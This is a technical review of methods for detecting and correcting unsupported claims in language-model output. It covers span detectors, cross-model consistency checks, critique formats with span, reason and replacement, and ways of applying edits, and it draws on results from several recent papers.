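Even a detector trained on the right task can do poorly on other data sets. The RAGTruth detector scores 0.835 on summaries from its own data set, but 0.323 on FaithBench, a set of summaries by ten language models, and 0.357 on a set of older summaries. Huang and Lane traced this partly to the frequency of errors in the training data. The RAGTruth detector was trained on summaries with few errors and marks too little on other data sets. PsiloQA was trained on a set in which 96% of the answers contained errors, so it marks errors almost everywhere. The training data should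 therefore have about the same proportion of clean texts as the detector's intended input.

Reasoning generally helped the prompted models a great deal. It raised GPT-5-mini's overall score from 0.425 to 0.498 and the much smaller Qwen3-4B's from 0.298 to 0.442. On clean texts, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 0.13 to 0.67 because it marked fewer sound passages as unsupported. However, the reasoning version of OLMo 3 7B scored lower than the ordinary version on questions with context (0.539 against 0.670). Automatic prompt optimisation, with five examples from each part of the benchmark, barely changed GPT-5-mini's overall score.

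GPT-5-mini's marks overlapped with 7,542 of the 10,066 spans that people had marked, or 75%. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 classify the other 2,524, and it attributed 64% of them to mistakes in the human labels. Most of the rest were subtle errors, such as a claim slightly broader than its source. If GPT-5.4's classifications were right, and the human labels on the spans GPT-5-mini found were also right, then GPT-5-mini found about 89% of the real errors. But nobody checked GPT-5.4's classifications by hand, and any overlap counted as finding a span.

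The benchmark has some weaknesses. RAGTruth supplies 41% of the examples, which favours the two detectors trained on it. Almost 2,000 of the summaries come from models that predate today's language models. The open questions and biographies came without evidence, so Huang and Lane had GPT-5 retrieve some afterwards, which may not match the evidence the annotators relied on. The average text is only 97 words long.

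Prompted models can also fail badly on unfamiliar material. On answers from coding assistants, Kovács and colleagues found that the best prompted model they tried had a span F1 of 0.22, against 0.60 for their tuned Qwen model. The prompted models often flagged correct new code as unsupported because it didn't appear in the existing files, when they should have checked whether it followed from the user's request. On a test in which half the answers had errors, MiniCheck had a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 1.00, so it must have flagged practically every answer.

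### Detecting errors without evidence

When a system has no document to check against and no way to search for one, it can compare the text with other models' answers to the same prompt, assuming that facts recur across the answers while invented details vary. *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (Goel, Schwartz and Qi, 2025) presents one such system, FINCH-ZK.

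FINCH-ZK rewords the prompt in several ways and collects ten answers from different models. It then splits the original answer into sentences, and a judge model compares each sentence with each of the ten answers. A comparison scores 0 if the other answer supports the sentence, 1 if it contradicts it and 0.5 if it doesn't settle the matter. The sentence's score is a weighted average:

score = sum of (weight × comparison score) ÷ sum of weights

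The weights reflect how reliable each answer is. With equal weights, a sentence scores (6 + 0 + 1) ÷ 10 = 0.7 if six answers contradict it, two support it and two do neither. A sentence counts as accurate if its score is at or below a threshold τ, contradicted if it is at or above 1 − τ, and neutral in between.

Goel and colleagues tested detection on FELM, a set of 847 answers in which people had labelled each segment. FINCH-ZK had a sentence-level F1 of 0.492, compared with 0.483 for GPT-4 with retrieved documents and 0.468 for SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method that looks for inconsistencies between a single model's answers. The GPT-4 result dates from 2023, so it is weak evidence about how consistency checking compares with retrieval today.

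Using several models to generate the answers made little difference to how well FINCH-ZK found bad sentences. When all ten answers came from Claude 4 Sonnet, the score fell only to 0.485. The choice of judge mattered more, and the score rose to 0.561 when Claude 4 Sonnet judged all the sentences in one call.

Correction has two stages. First, for each sentence labelled contradicted or neutral, the judge summarises the problem, and an "improver" model rewrites the sentence using that summary and the conflicting answers. The other sentences stay unchanged. Second, the improver writes a new version of the whole response using the corrected text and some of the sampled answers.

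A biography of the computer scientist Leslie Lamport shows the difference between the stages. The original stated that his doctorate was from the University of California, Berkeley. The first stage changed that to Brandeis University and left the other sentences alone. The second stage rewrote the whole passage and added several awards and a paragraph on his software. The result may be a better biography, but it doesn't meet the condition that a correction should keep what was already sound.

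In a blind comparison, people preferred the final version to the original on 42 of 50 questions. But the average length had grown from 153 to 229 tokens, so people may have been rewarding extra detail as much as accuracy.

Goel and colleagues also tested correction on GPQA-diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 71.7% to 75.8% for Claude 4 Sonnet, or about eight more questions, and from 68.2% to 76.8% for Llama 4 Maverick. The gain disappeared without answers from other models, and it shrank to one percentage point without the sentence-by-sentence stage. Using a variety of models therefore seems to matter for correction, even though it barely helped detection.

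The measured gains were much larger when a language model judged the full responses, but they are hard to believe. The judge rated 90.9% of the corrected Llama responses as accurate, although only 76.8% contained the right answer choice.

Detection and correction together take about 40 times as much compute as writing the original answer, or 12 times with three samples and a less compute-intensive way of judging. The greater problem is that models can make the same mistake, and Goel and colleagues warn that consistency reinforces a false statement when models keep repeating it. The method may also penalise true but obscure details, because few of the other answers will mention them. Checking against a relevant document is probably better if a search can find one.

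### How far people agree

Span scores are only as reliable as the human labels used to compute them, and people often mark different words. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), seven of the paper's authors marked errors in the same 12 short texts, which models had written from data such as weather forecasts. Their agreement averaged an F1 of 0.444. They also had to agree on the type of error, and the six types included repetition and awkward phrasing, so the task was harder than marking only unsupported claims.

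Paid annotators who had passed a qualifying test did no better than language models. Kasner and colleagues judged 45% of the annotators' marks fully correct, compared with 50% of the models'. In another 17 of the 108 human marks, the annotators had found a real problem but given it the wrong type. Clear instructions help, as Llama 3.3's agreement with the researchers' own labels fell from 0.20 to 0.11 when they removed the detailed guidelines from the prompt.

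Trained experts can do much better. Liu, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *MisSpans*, had two language professionals compare fake news stories with the real ones and mark every false detail. After several rounds of practice and discussion, their F1 was between 0.70 and 0.76 when spans had to match exactly, and about 0.85 when any overlap counted. They mostly agreed on what was false, but often differed over whether to mark one long span or several short ones, and either choice could be reasonable. The best models scored about 0.30 on exact matches and 0.43 on overlaps, so they were missing far more than boundary disputes could explain.

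Annotators still disagree when they mark whole sentences. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), individual annotators were right about 77% of the time after two rounds of training. When two of them agreed, they were right 89% of the time.

These studies suggest a rough ceiling for detector scores on human labels. If two experts follow the same detailed rules, their character-overlap F1 should fall between their exact and overlapping agreement, at about 0.7 to 0.85. With looser rules it may be nearer 0.6, which is roughly the F1 equivalent of the UCSC team's overlap of 0.43 with the official spans. A detector that scores well above these levels has probably either learned the annotators' habits or received credit for texts with no errors. Tests with artificial errors have no such ceiling, because the program that inserted each error recorded its exact position.

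### Choosing a detector

The best choice depends mainly on how closely the text resembles a detector's training data, and on what evidence is available.

| Text and evidence | Detector to try first | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many short answers from retrieved passages | A token classifier such as LettuceDetect | Poor results on unfamiliar texts |
| Varied prose with supplied or retrieved evidence | A current reasoning model with a detailed prompt | Marks too much |
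| Code or the output of software tools | The tuned Qwen model from Kovács and colleagues | Learned mostly from artificial errors |
| No evidence available | Comparison across several models | Errors that the models share |

For a long report, the second row will usually apply. The prompted models in the main comparisons, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and o3, date from 2025, so a current model may well do better than they did. Screening the report with a sentence classifier first would reduce the cost, though it could miss some errors.

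With any detector, it is probably safer to check a long text one section at a time, against only the source passages relevant to that section. Dong and colleagues found that detection generally got worse as the evidence grew longer. RAGTruth's examples average 801 tokens and the longest has 2,632, so good scores on it are weak evidence of how well a detector will work on a report of several thousand words with dozens of sources.

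False flags deserve more weight than they get in most benchmarks. If 2% of a report's claims are wrong, a detector that flags 5% of the correct claims will produce more false flags than true ones. Some detectors give a confidence score, and raising the threshold would remove some false flags, but the detector would also miss more errors.

Kasner and colleagues recommend checking a model's marks against a sample that experts have marked. For correction, the sample should come from the kind of text that the system will edit and include many passages with no errors. Counting how many real errors the detector's marks overlap, and how many marks overlap no error, is more useful than computing F1. A prompted detector is worth running on the sample more than once, since it can mark different spans each time.

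## Writing the critique

A flagged span shows the rewriting model where a problem is, but not what is wrong or what to write instead. The critic uses the evidence to work out both, and records them so that a person or a program can inspect them before the rewriting model changes the text.

### What each field does

Suppose the evidence is this invented passage:

> The Harwick bridge opened to traffic in May 2019. The county spent £41 million on it, £6 million more than the council had approved.

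A model's report on local transport contains the sentence "The Harwick bridge opened in 2019 at a cost of £6 million." The finished critique would look like this:

| Field | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Span | "£6 million" |
| Replacement | "£41 million" |
| Reason | The passage gives £41 million as the cost of the bridge. £6 million is the amount by which the county overspent. |

The span limits the edit to the faulty words, so the correct date is left alone. Because "£6 million" could appear elsewhere in the report, the record should also store its sentence or character position.

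With the replacement, the rewriting model doesn't have to look up the answer again. Given only the span, it might subtract one figure from the other and write "£35 million", which is the approved budget, or it might delete the cost.

The reason matters most when other text depends on the error. If the next sentence of the report calls the bridge cheap, a model given only the new figure may leave that sentence unchanged. The reason also lets a reviewer judge the critique without rereading the whole source.

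The right replacement for an absent claim is often an empty one. If the report had added that a Danish firm designed the bridge, the critic would mark that clause as the span, leave the replacement empty, and give as the reason that the passage doesn't name the designer. The format has to allow empty replacements, because otherwise the critic would have to write something in place of the claim.

### Detect, Critique, Refine

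*Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* tests critiques with all three fields on summaries of a source document. Its method, Detect, Critique, Refine, works as follows:

1. A program splits the summary into sentences.
2. MiniCheck compares each sentence with the document and labels it sound or faulty. If every sentence is sound, the summary stays as it is.
3. For each faulty sentence, the critic reads the document, the whole summary and the sentence, then writes a critique.
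4. The rewriting model receives the document, the summary and all the critiques together. It makes the edits in one pass, with an instruction to change as little as possible.

The researchers chose a single pass over sentence-by-sentence edits so that the model could fit each change to its context.

They tried GPT-4 as both critic and rewriter, and also trained two small models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, for both jobs. The small models learned by distillation, which means they were trained to imitate GPT-4's output. Llama 2 first wrote about 2,400 summaries of news interviews and other documents, roughly half of them with errors. GPT-4 then listed the errors in each faulty summary, giving the span, the type of error, the reason and the fix. The seven error types include attaching a fact to the wrong person, stating an opinion as fact and changing "may" to "must".

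A program used a fixed template to turn each record into prose, giving the reason first, then the span, then the fix. The bridge critique would end, "The error span is: '£6 million'. To fix this, consider changing the span to '£41 million'." GPT-4 also wrote a revised summary from each set of critiques, and the small rewriting models learned from those summaries.

The researchers compared the method with three simpler ones. In the simplest, the rewriting model gets a general instruction to fix inconsistencies. In another, the critic examines every sentence and writes either a critique or "no error" before the rewrite. In the last, MiniCheck finds the faulty summaries, but the rewriting model gets only a general instruction. The researchers trained the small models separately for each method.

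One test set was 267 summaries of news interviews from TofuEval, averaging about 50 words each. People had already marked the faulty sentences in them. The other was 272 summaries, averaging about 230 words each, from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. GPT-4 scored each summary's factual consistency from 1 to 5 before and after revision. The table gives the average change.

| Method | TofuEval, tuned Llama 3 | TofuEval, GPT-4 | UltraChat, tuned Llama 3 | UltraChat, GPT-4 |
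| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General instruction only | +0.20 | +0.22 | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| Critique every sentence, then rewrite | +0.04 | +0.49 | +0.02 | +0.28 |
| Detect, then general instruction | +0.19 | +0.47 | +0.08 | +0.27 |
| Detect, Critique, Refine | +0.33 | +0.53 | +0.04 | +0.21 |

The gains look small partly because the original TofuEval summaries already averaged about 4.45. GPT-4 with the full method raised the average to 4.97, leaving almost no room for further improvement.

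For the tuned Llama 3 models on TofuEval, the full method clearly beat all three alternatives. For GPT-4, it was significantly better than only one of them, the general instruction by itself. Once a summary was flagged as containing an error, GPT-4 could mostly find and fix the error without a critique.

The results are more mixed on UltraChat, where the summaries are closer in length to a report section. GPT-4 did slightly better there when it critiqued every sentence itself. The tuned Llama 3 models barely raised the 1-to-5 score, although in side-by-side comparisons GPT-4 rated their revision higher in 14% of cases and the original higher in 4%. The tuned Llama 2 models lowered the score by 0.10.

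In this experiment, GPT-4 wrote the training critiques, did some of the rewriting and graded the results, and its grading instructions listed the same seven error types as its critique instructions. That probably favoured edits in GPT-4's own style. But this bias can't explain everything, because the full method also scored higher on AlignScore, which doesn't involve GPT-4, for the tuned Llama 3 models on both test sets.

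### How much each field helps

To test the content of the critique, the researchers trained another Llama 3 critic to give only the span. An untuned Llama 3 rewrote the text with each kind of critique.

| Critique | TofuEval, change in score | UltraChat, change in score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Span only | +0.19 | +0.04 |
| Span, reason and replacement | +0.39 | +0.19 |

The full critique doubled the gain on TofuEval. Because the researchers added the reason and the replacement together, the test can't show how much each contributed. The replacement may account for most of the improvement when a figure is wrong, and the reason may account for most of it when the meaning has shifted subtly.

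A long critique that doesn't point to a specific span can be worse than none. The researchers also tried three existing critics, Shepherd, UltraCM and SelFee, which comment on a text as a whole. With the same untuned Llama 3 doing the rewriting, Shepherd and UltraCM each raised the TofuEval score by 0.09, but the larger version of SelFee lowered it by 0.15. These critics can miss unsupported claims. For a summary about a Mars rover, Shepherd's comment was that it should give the exact landing date, and UltraCM's was that it could use "a bit more excitement". Only the tuned critic flagged the rover's mission to study geology and climate, which the source didn't mention.

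People can write these critiques too. *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (Liu, Deb and colleagues, 2023) presents DeFacto, a data set in which people explained what was inconsistent in a summary, gave instructions for correcting it and edited the summary themselves. The explanations serve as the reason in a critique, and the instructions serve as the replacement. Because DeFacto also includes the human edits, researchers can test separately whether a model can follow a good critique, write one, or do both. Models fine-tuned on this data learned to make summaries more consistent, while the large language models of the time did poorly without this fine-tuning.

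A model often fails to correct an error even when given its exact location. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini its own wrong solutions to mathematics problems, told it they were wrong and let it try again up to three times. In some runs they also marked the suspect text, using either their detector, which scores every token, or reference labels from GPT-5 and o3.

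| Location given | Repaired on the first try | Repaired within three tries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8.5% | 16.9% |
| Suspect paragraphs | 8.9% | 19.1% |
| Suspect tokens, from the detector | 11.4% | 19.9% |
| Reference error spans | 14.4% | 20.3% |

Precise locations helped most on the first try. After three tries, the advantage shrank to 3.4 percentage points, and about 80% of the solutions were still wrong. The test also stopped as soon as the model reached the right answer, which requires an answer key that a real system wouldn't have.

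Pointing to the error helped much more in a test on clinical notes. Gema, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Edinburgh Clinical NLP at MEDIQA-CORR 2024*, trained a small model to find the wrong diagnosis or treatment in a note, then gave its guess to GPT-3.5 as a hint. The corrections' score for similarity to the right answer rose from 0.50 to 0.73. They had trained the small model on part of one validation set, so the gain may be overstated. The hint made no useful difference when GPT-3.5 had to reason at length before answering.

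A wrong diagnosis in a clinical note can often be replaced with another term that fits the rest of the note, but a mistake in a proof can invalidate every later step. Most errors in a report are probably more like the wrong diagnosis, and the evidence often contains the right wording. But if the error is in a calculation or a chain of argument, a critique that only marks its location will probably not be enough.

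### Whether the critic needs a separate detector

A critic can look for errors itself, or it can critique only the sentences that a detector has flagged. *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* compares both approaches on the TofuEval sentences with human-written descriptions of the errors. GPT-4 judged whether each critique described the same error as the human description.

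| Critic | Arrangement | Same error | Different error | No error found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tuned Llama 3 | Alone | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| Tuned Llama 3 | Behind MiniCheck | 58% | 6% | 36% |
| Untuned Llama 3 | Behind MiniCheck | 56% | 8% | 36% |
| GPT-4 | Alone | 76% | 6% | 18% |
| GPT-4 | Behind MiniCheck | 61% | 1% | 38% |

The detector seems indispensable for the tuned Llama 3 critic. When the critic had to both detect errors and write critiques, it output "no error" almost every time. The researchers think it had learned the easier of two possible outputs, since half of its training sentences were sound and all of those had the same short answer. This failure came from one training method, so it doesn't show that small models can't do both jobs.

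The detector limited GPT-4's results. MiniCheck missed 36% of the faulty sentences, and these were never passed to the critic. Any critic used with MiniCheck could therefore match at most 64% of the human notes, and GPT-4 came close to that limit.

But the table includes only sentences that had errors, so it doesn't count false flags. Working alone, GPT-4 left 8% of the TofuEval summaries unchanged, although about 57% had no errors, so it must have edited at least 49% of the summaries unnecessarily. When MiniCheck screened the summaries first, GPT-4 left 51% unchanged. GPT-4's own grading suggests that the extra edits seldom made a summary less accurate, but they still reduce retention, and they would be a nuisance in a text that people had already approved.

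MiniCheck also raises many false flags. Only 54% of the sentences it flagged on TofuEval were faulty. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on faulty and sound sentences, was 73.6%, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 17% of the sound ones. At that rate, a 100-sentence report with two errors would get about 16 false flags and one or two true ones.

The critic should be able to reject those flags, but Detect, Critique, Refine makes that difficult. It prompts the critic to explain the inconsistent span in the sentence, with no option to answer that there isn't one. The researchers read 50 critiques from each model. GPT-4 still proposed no change in 20% of them, and the tuned Llama 3 critic in 2%.

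Gema and colleagues tried a neater way to let the model reject a suspected error. They prompted GPT-3.5 for possible replacements, added the original wording to the list, and had the model choose. If it picked the original, the system treated the note as having no error. This worked better than prompting without a located span but worse than their best method that used one, so the option to keep the original wording may prevent some good corrections.

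More recent evidence suggests a small model can do both jobs with the right training data. In *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained FenCE, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3, to write a critique of a claim and then give a verdict of supported, contradictory or unverified. They started from data sets of claims that people had already labelled. A larger Llama 3 model wrote a critique and a verdict for each claim, and they kept the example only if the verdict matched the human label. Of 45 examples they checked by hand, 43 had accurate critiques.

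On a benchmark of ten data sets, the same model trained only on the human labels had a balanced accuracy of 71.8%. Adding critiques raised this to 73.7%, and adding documents from web searches and other tools raised it to 74.7%, the same as MiniCheck. Some of the first gain may come from the filter, which also removed examples with doubtful labels. FenCE therefore matches a dedicated detector and also produces explanations for its verdicts, but it evaluates whole claims, so a separate method has to find the span.

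Whether a method needs a detector also depends on how many of the texts contain errors. DeFacto's summaries were short and very often wrong, and *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* gives this as a reason why a method built on them could work without a detector. That reason doesn't apply to a report by a current model, since nearly all of its sentences are sound.

The GPT-4 and Llama models in the direct comparison date from 2023 and 2024, so their exact percentages are a poor guide to current models, but the trade-off also appeared with a newer one. In the detector tests on RAGTruth, prompted GPT-5 found more of the marked errors than the trained detectors did, but it also marked far more text that the annotators had left alone. For a long report, it is probably best to have a strong current model both find and critique the errors, then require a separate verifier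 to agree before any edit is made. The verifier will block some good corrections, but false flags are the bigger danger when only 2% of the claims are wrong.

### Choosing among several critiques

A language model can write a different critique each time it runs, and some critiques will contain made-up claims. Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem with error-informed refinement, a method for improving long answers to questions. They had experts mark five kinds of fault in answers by people and GPT-4, and explain each fault. They then trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 critic on the most troublesome kind, missing information. The critic labels each sentence complete or incomplete and gives a reason for every incomplete one.

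The experts often cited web pages in their explanations. The critic learned to do the same but had no pages to cite, and it invented references in about 20% of the test cases. To reduce this, Sachdeva and colleagues sampled 20 critiques of each answer and used a two-step process to choose one.

The first step compares the labels. Each critique scores the share of the 20 samples that label every sentence in the same way, and only those with the highest score go forward. The second step compares the words of the reasons:

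score of a reason = sum over its words of the number of sampled reasons containing that word ÷ number of words in the reason

A made-up web address is likely to appear in only one sample, so it lowers the average, while a detail that most samples mention raises it. This procedure cut invented references to about 10% of cases, but the test set had only about 51 answers, so the drop was from roughly ten cases to five.

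The chosen critiques helped the rewriting model more than a general request for a more complete and accurate answer. On ELI5, a large set of questions from Reddit, an automatic grader found errors in 22.9% of the original answers, 6.1% of those revised with the general request, and 3.8% of those revised with the critiques. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, the figures were 34.8%, 18.7% and 16.6%. On the experts' own test set, both methods removed nearly all the errors the grader could detect.

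These results don't carry over directly to unsupported claims. The critic looked for gaps and had no evidence, so its critiques lead the rewriting model to add material, which can create new unsupported claims. The selection method should work with any critic, but it favours agreement, so it will select a mistake that most of the samples share. The word count may also favour bland reasons in common words over a precise one that cites the right figure. Comparing the replacements would be a simpler test for factual corrections. If 18 of 20 critiques propose "£41 million", that figure is fairly likely to be right. If they split between three figures, a person should probably check.

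### Faulty critiques

A critique can flag a real error and still fail to fix it. *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* gives several examples from its tuned critics, which show the kinds of fault but not how common each is.

One summary stated that three missing sailors all belonged to a certain Navy squadron. According to a human annotator, one did and the other two were assigned to an aircraft carrier. The critic marked the squadron's name and proposed replacing it with the same name preceded by "the". A rewriting model that made this change would leave the error in place. The critic had also marked the wrong span, since the error was in the words "All three". Gema and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked GPT-3.5 for replacements. It often returned the flagged term or a synonym until they added an instruction forbidding both.

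In another case, the critic gave a sound reason but suggested a replacement that didn't address it. A summary described a postal worker's exposure to anthrax as "one of over 40 cases nationwide". The critic objected that the source gave no number of cases, then suggested "over 40 cases nationwide". The rewriting model made the change, which kept the unsupported number and made the sentence ungrammatical. An empty replacement would have solved the problem.

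A wrong replacement can also introduce a new falsehood. A summary of a diplomatic dispute stated that Russia was closing the US consulate in Saint Petersburg and that the United States was closing the Russian consulate in Washington. The source didn't mention a Russian consulate in Washington, so the flag was correct. But the Llama 2 critic changed the location to Saint Petersburg, which would mean the United States was closing a Russian consulate in Russia. The Llama 3 critic proposed repeating the statement about the American consulate, which was true to the source but redundant.

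A critic's reason sometimes undermines its verdict. One flagged sentence stated that an Iranian force reported to the Supreme Leader and that Iran made decisions by building consensus. GPT-4 objected only to the first half and cited an interview that described Iran's government as working by consensus. The Llama 3 critic objected to the second half, on the grounds that the interview mentioned consensus-building but didn't explicitly describe decision-making that way. The Llama 2 critic claimed that the source denied any reporting line to the Supreme Leader, when at most the source didn't mention one, and its replacement asserted the opposite of the original claim.

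A critique can also be right but incomplete. One summary claimed that an exam had caused controversy "since its implementation in 2005". The critic correctly removed the year because the source didn't give it. A human annotator also noticed that the source didn't mention a long-running controversy, a claim the critic's edit would have left in.

Simple checks would catch many of these faults before the rewrite:

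| Check | Example it would catch |
| --- | --- |
| The replacement differs from the span, ignoring case, punctuation and articles | The sailors' squadron |
| Every number and name in the replacement appears in the evidence | The 40 anthrax cases |
| A verifier accepts the sentence with the replacement pasted in | The consulate in Saint Petersburg |
| A second model, given the evidence and the reason, reaches the same verdict | Iran's decision-making |

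An ordinary program can run the first two with almost no computation. Clumsy grammar doesn't matter for the third, because it tests only the facts. The fourth resembles the filter that Xie and colleagues used on their training data, but uses a second model instead of the human label. None of them would reliably catch the incomplete critique of the exam, so the revised sentence still needs checking.

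If a critique fails, the system can send it back to the critic with an explanation of what went wrong. If the second attempt also fails, it is safer to leave the sentence unchanged and flag it for human review, because rewriting models tend to follow bad critiques as readily as good ones.

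## Passing the critique to the rewriting model

A critique can be right in every field and still lead to a bad edit. The software has to find the span in the text again, put in the new wording and leave everything else alone, and any of these steps can fail.

Suppose the report on local transport contains this passage:

> The Harwick bridge opened in 2019 at a cost of £6 million. At that price it was a bargain for the county. The project ran £6 million over budget.

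As before, £6 million is really the overspend, and the critique replaces it with the true cost, £41 million. The first sentence should become:

> The Harwick bridge opened in 2019 at a cost of £41 million.

But "£6 million" also appears in the last sentence, where it is correct. A program that replaced both would write that the project ran £41 million over budget. The second sentence also needs revising, since it calls the bridge a bargain based on the wrong price.

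### Finding the span again

The critique can locate its span by character offsets or by a verbatim quotation. Counting from zero, the faulty "£6 million" starts at character 47 and stops just before character 57. Offsets distinguish between identical phrases, but they can become wrong when the text changes. Replacing "£6 million" with "£41 million" adds one character, which moves everything after it by one. If another critique calls for deleting the "bargain" sentence, a program using the old offsets will delete the space before it and leave its full stop behind. Applying the edits from the end of the text backwards avoids this, because an edit doesn't move anything before it.

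Language models are also bad at producing character offsets. They read tokens rather than characters, so they guess the numbers. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) compares several ways for a model to point to part of its input. The table gives character-overlap F1 for Llama 3.3 70B on two of the paper's four tasks. In one, the model marked the names of people, places and organisations. In the other, it had to find a phrase only where certain words came before or after it, so it had to tell identical phrases apart.

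| How the model gives the span | Names | Repeated phrases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Character offsets | 27.7% | 36.6% |
| Character offsets, with positions printed in the text | 70.0% | 84.4% |
| Quotation | 81.7% | 48.5% |
| Quotation with an occurrence number | 81.6% | 86.5% |
| Copy of the whole text with tags around the span | 82.8% | 79.5% |

Quotation works well for names, most of which are unambiguous, but poorly for repeated phrases. Adding an occurrence number ("the second £6 million") fixes most of these cases. But the texts in this task were only about 100 words long, and models count unreliably, so occurrence numbers are probably less reliable in a long report. Quoting a few neighbouring words avoids the need to count. In the bridge passage, for example, "at a cost of £6 million" appears only once.

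Some quotations can't be found in the text because models tend to tidy what they copy. Given "Saint - Gaudens", with spaces around the hyphen, Llama returned "Saint-Gaudens", which a search of the input couldn't find. Semin and colleagues note that models also correct typos and even false statements while copying. This is a problem for a critic that has to quote false statements, since it may return the corrected figure, such as "£41 million", instead of the one in the text. A looser search that tolerates small differences would find "Saint - Gaudens", but it might also match "£6 million" to "£16 million".

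LogitMatch, a method from Semin and colleagues, prevents misquotation by restricting the model, while it writes a quotation, to tokens that continue a passage of the input. This requires control over how the model chooses each token, so it suits models that people run on their own machines. If a phrase appears twice in the input, LogitMatch doesn't determine which occurrence the quotation refers to.

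### Edits with a unique anchor

Kai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of handoff in *CLFEC*, using professional Chinese writing about current affairs, finance, law and medicine. They took correct paragraphs averaging 466 characters and gave each one language errors, a single factual error, both or neither.

Their benchmark stores each correct edit as four fields: start, end, original and replacement. In one legal text, the edit starts at character 191, ends before character 195, and changes a maximum fine of 300,000 yuan to 500,000. Storing the original words as well as the position lets a program check that those words are still at that position.

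The models under test return the original wording and the corrected wording, and a program locates the original, so the models don't have to give positions. In the most elaborate version, the model works as an agent that proceeds in steps and can call tools. It lists the facts and passages to check, searches the web for evidence on the facts, and submits each edit to a checking tool. This tool is an ordinary program that accepts an edit only if the quoted original, its anchor, occurs exactly once in the text. It returns an error message if, for example, the anchor is missing, the anchor appears several times or the edit changes nothing. The model can then try again. In the bridge passage, the tool would reject "£6 million" as an anchor and accept "at a cost of £6 million".

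Kai and colleagues compared the agent with three simpler methods. The first prompts the model to correct the text without retrieved evidence. The second, a two-stage method, corrects the language, then retrieves evidence and corrects the facts in the new version. The third, a single-pass method, retrieves evidence and corrects both kinds of error together. The table gives F1 for corrections across the benchmark.

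| Method | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-235B | GLM-4.7 | Kimi-K2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No retrieval | 39.6% | 33.8% | 49.1% | 48.1% |
| Two stages | 41.6% | 31.0% | 57.1% | 55.1% |
| Single pass | 52.3% | 34.7% | 65.8% | 65.3% |
| Agent | 60.5% | 31.7% | 61.9% | 64.5% |

These scores are probably too low in absolute terms, because an edit counts only if its location and wording match a single reference exactly. Three commercial proofreading products scored between 22% and 29%, and below 9% on paragraphs whose only error was factual.

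The single pass beat two stages with every model, mostly because it made fewer needless edits. With GLM-4.7, precision was 62.9% in a single pass and 48.9% in two stages, while recall was almost the same. Kai and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. A second round of correction is another opportunity to change text that was fine, and the first round moves or rewords text, so later edits can no longer be matched to it. The similar recall suggests that needless edits were the main problem, since unmatched edits would lower recall. But on paragraphs with only a factual error, recall was four to six points lower in two stages for three of the four models, so unmatched edits may have had some effect too. It is safer to write all the critiques against one version of the text and apply them together.

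A separate language pass can also make a factual error look polished. Kai and colleagues describe a medical note with a misspelled diagnosis of urethritis. Models often corrected the spelling but kept the diagnosis, even though the symptoms pointed to vaginitis.

On paragraphs with only a factual error, the average F1 for Qwen, GLM and Kimi rose from 21.1% without retrieval to 50.9% in a single pass with it. These averages exclude DeepSeek because its no-retrieval scores for these paragraphs are identical to its scores for the mixed ones, which looks like a copying mistake. The published averages, which include DeepSeek, are 26.9% and 49.7%. The inserted errors were often in details, such as a date or a digit in an amount, that a model can't be expected to know from memory.

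### Needless edits in clean text

Precision also fell as the text got cleaner. For GLM-4.7 in a single pass, it was 72.1% on the mixed paragraphs, 64.2% on those with only language errors and 52.6% on those with only a factual error. Some of this is arithmetic, because a fixed number of needless edits makes up a larger share of the total when there are fewer real errors to fix. But the needless edits seem to have become more common too. Combining the edit rates with the precision figures gives this estimate for GLM-4.7:

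| Paragraphs | Real errors per 100 characters | Edits that match no real error, per 100 characters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both kinds of error | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Language errors only | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| One factual error only | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| No errors | 0.00 | 0.43 |

At that last rate, a clean paragraph of average length would get two needless edits. The models often gave vague reasons for these edits, such as "more formal". Kai and colleagues think that telling a model to correct errors leads it to make changes even where none are needed.

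That result is worrying for anyone correcting a good draft. The benchmark has about 49 errors per 10,000 characters, but when Kai and colleagues ran the three commercial products on published professional texts and checked the flags by hand, they confirmed an average of only four.

The agent cut GLM's edits to clean text from 0.43 to 0.15 per 100 characters and DeepSeek's from 1.09 to 0.39. Kai and colleagues credit the task list that the agent has to write before editing. The checking tool may also have helped, but the results don't separate the two effects. But only DeepSeek had a higher overall F1 with the agent than in a single pass.

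### Substitution or rewriting

Once a program has located the span, it can paste in the replacement. This takes little compute, leaves a record of every change, and can't alter anything outside the span. It works for the bridge's cost, where one figure replaces another. It fails when the replacement doesn't fit the grammar of the surrounding sentence, and it leaves the "bargain" sentence unchanged unless a separate critique covers it.

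A rewriting model can handle both problems if it receives the whole passage and all the critiques together, as in Detect, Critique, Refine. Given a reason that mentions the true cost, it could also remove the "bargain" sentence:

> The Harwick bridge opened in 2019 at a cost of £41 million. The project ran £6 million over budget.

A model that rewrites the whole text has to reproduce every word it was supposed to leave alone, and it may change some of them. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) measured such damage with 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 professional fields. Even the best models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content over 20 interactions. Those jobs involved much deeper edits than replacing a figure, and stronger models have come out since. But the errors were sparse, severe and easy to miss,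 and they built up over time, so it makes sense to send a rewriting model only the affected paragraph and to limit the number of passes.

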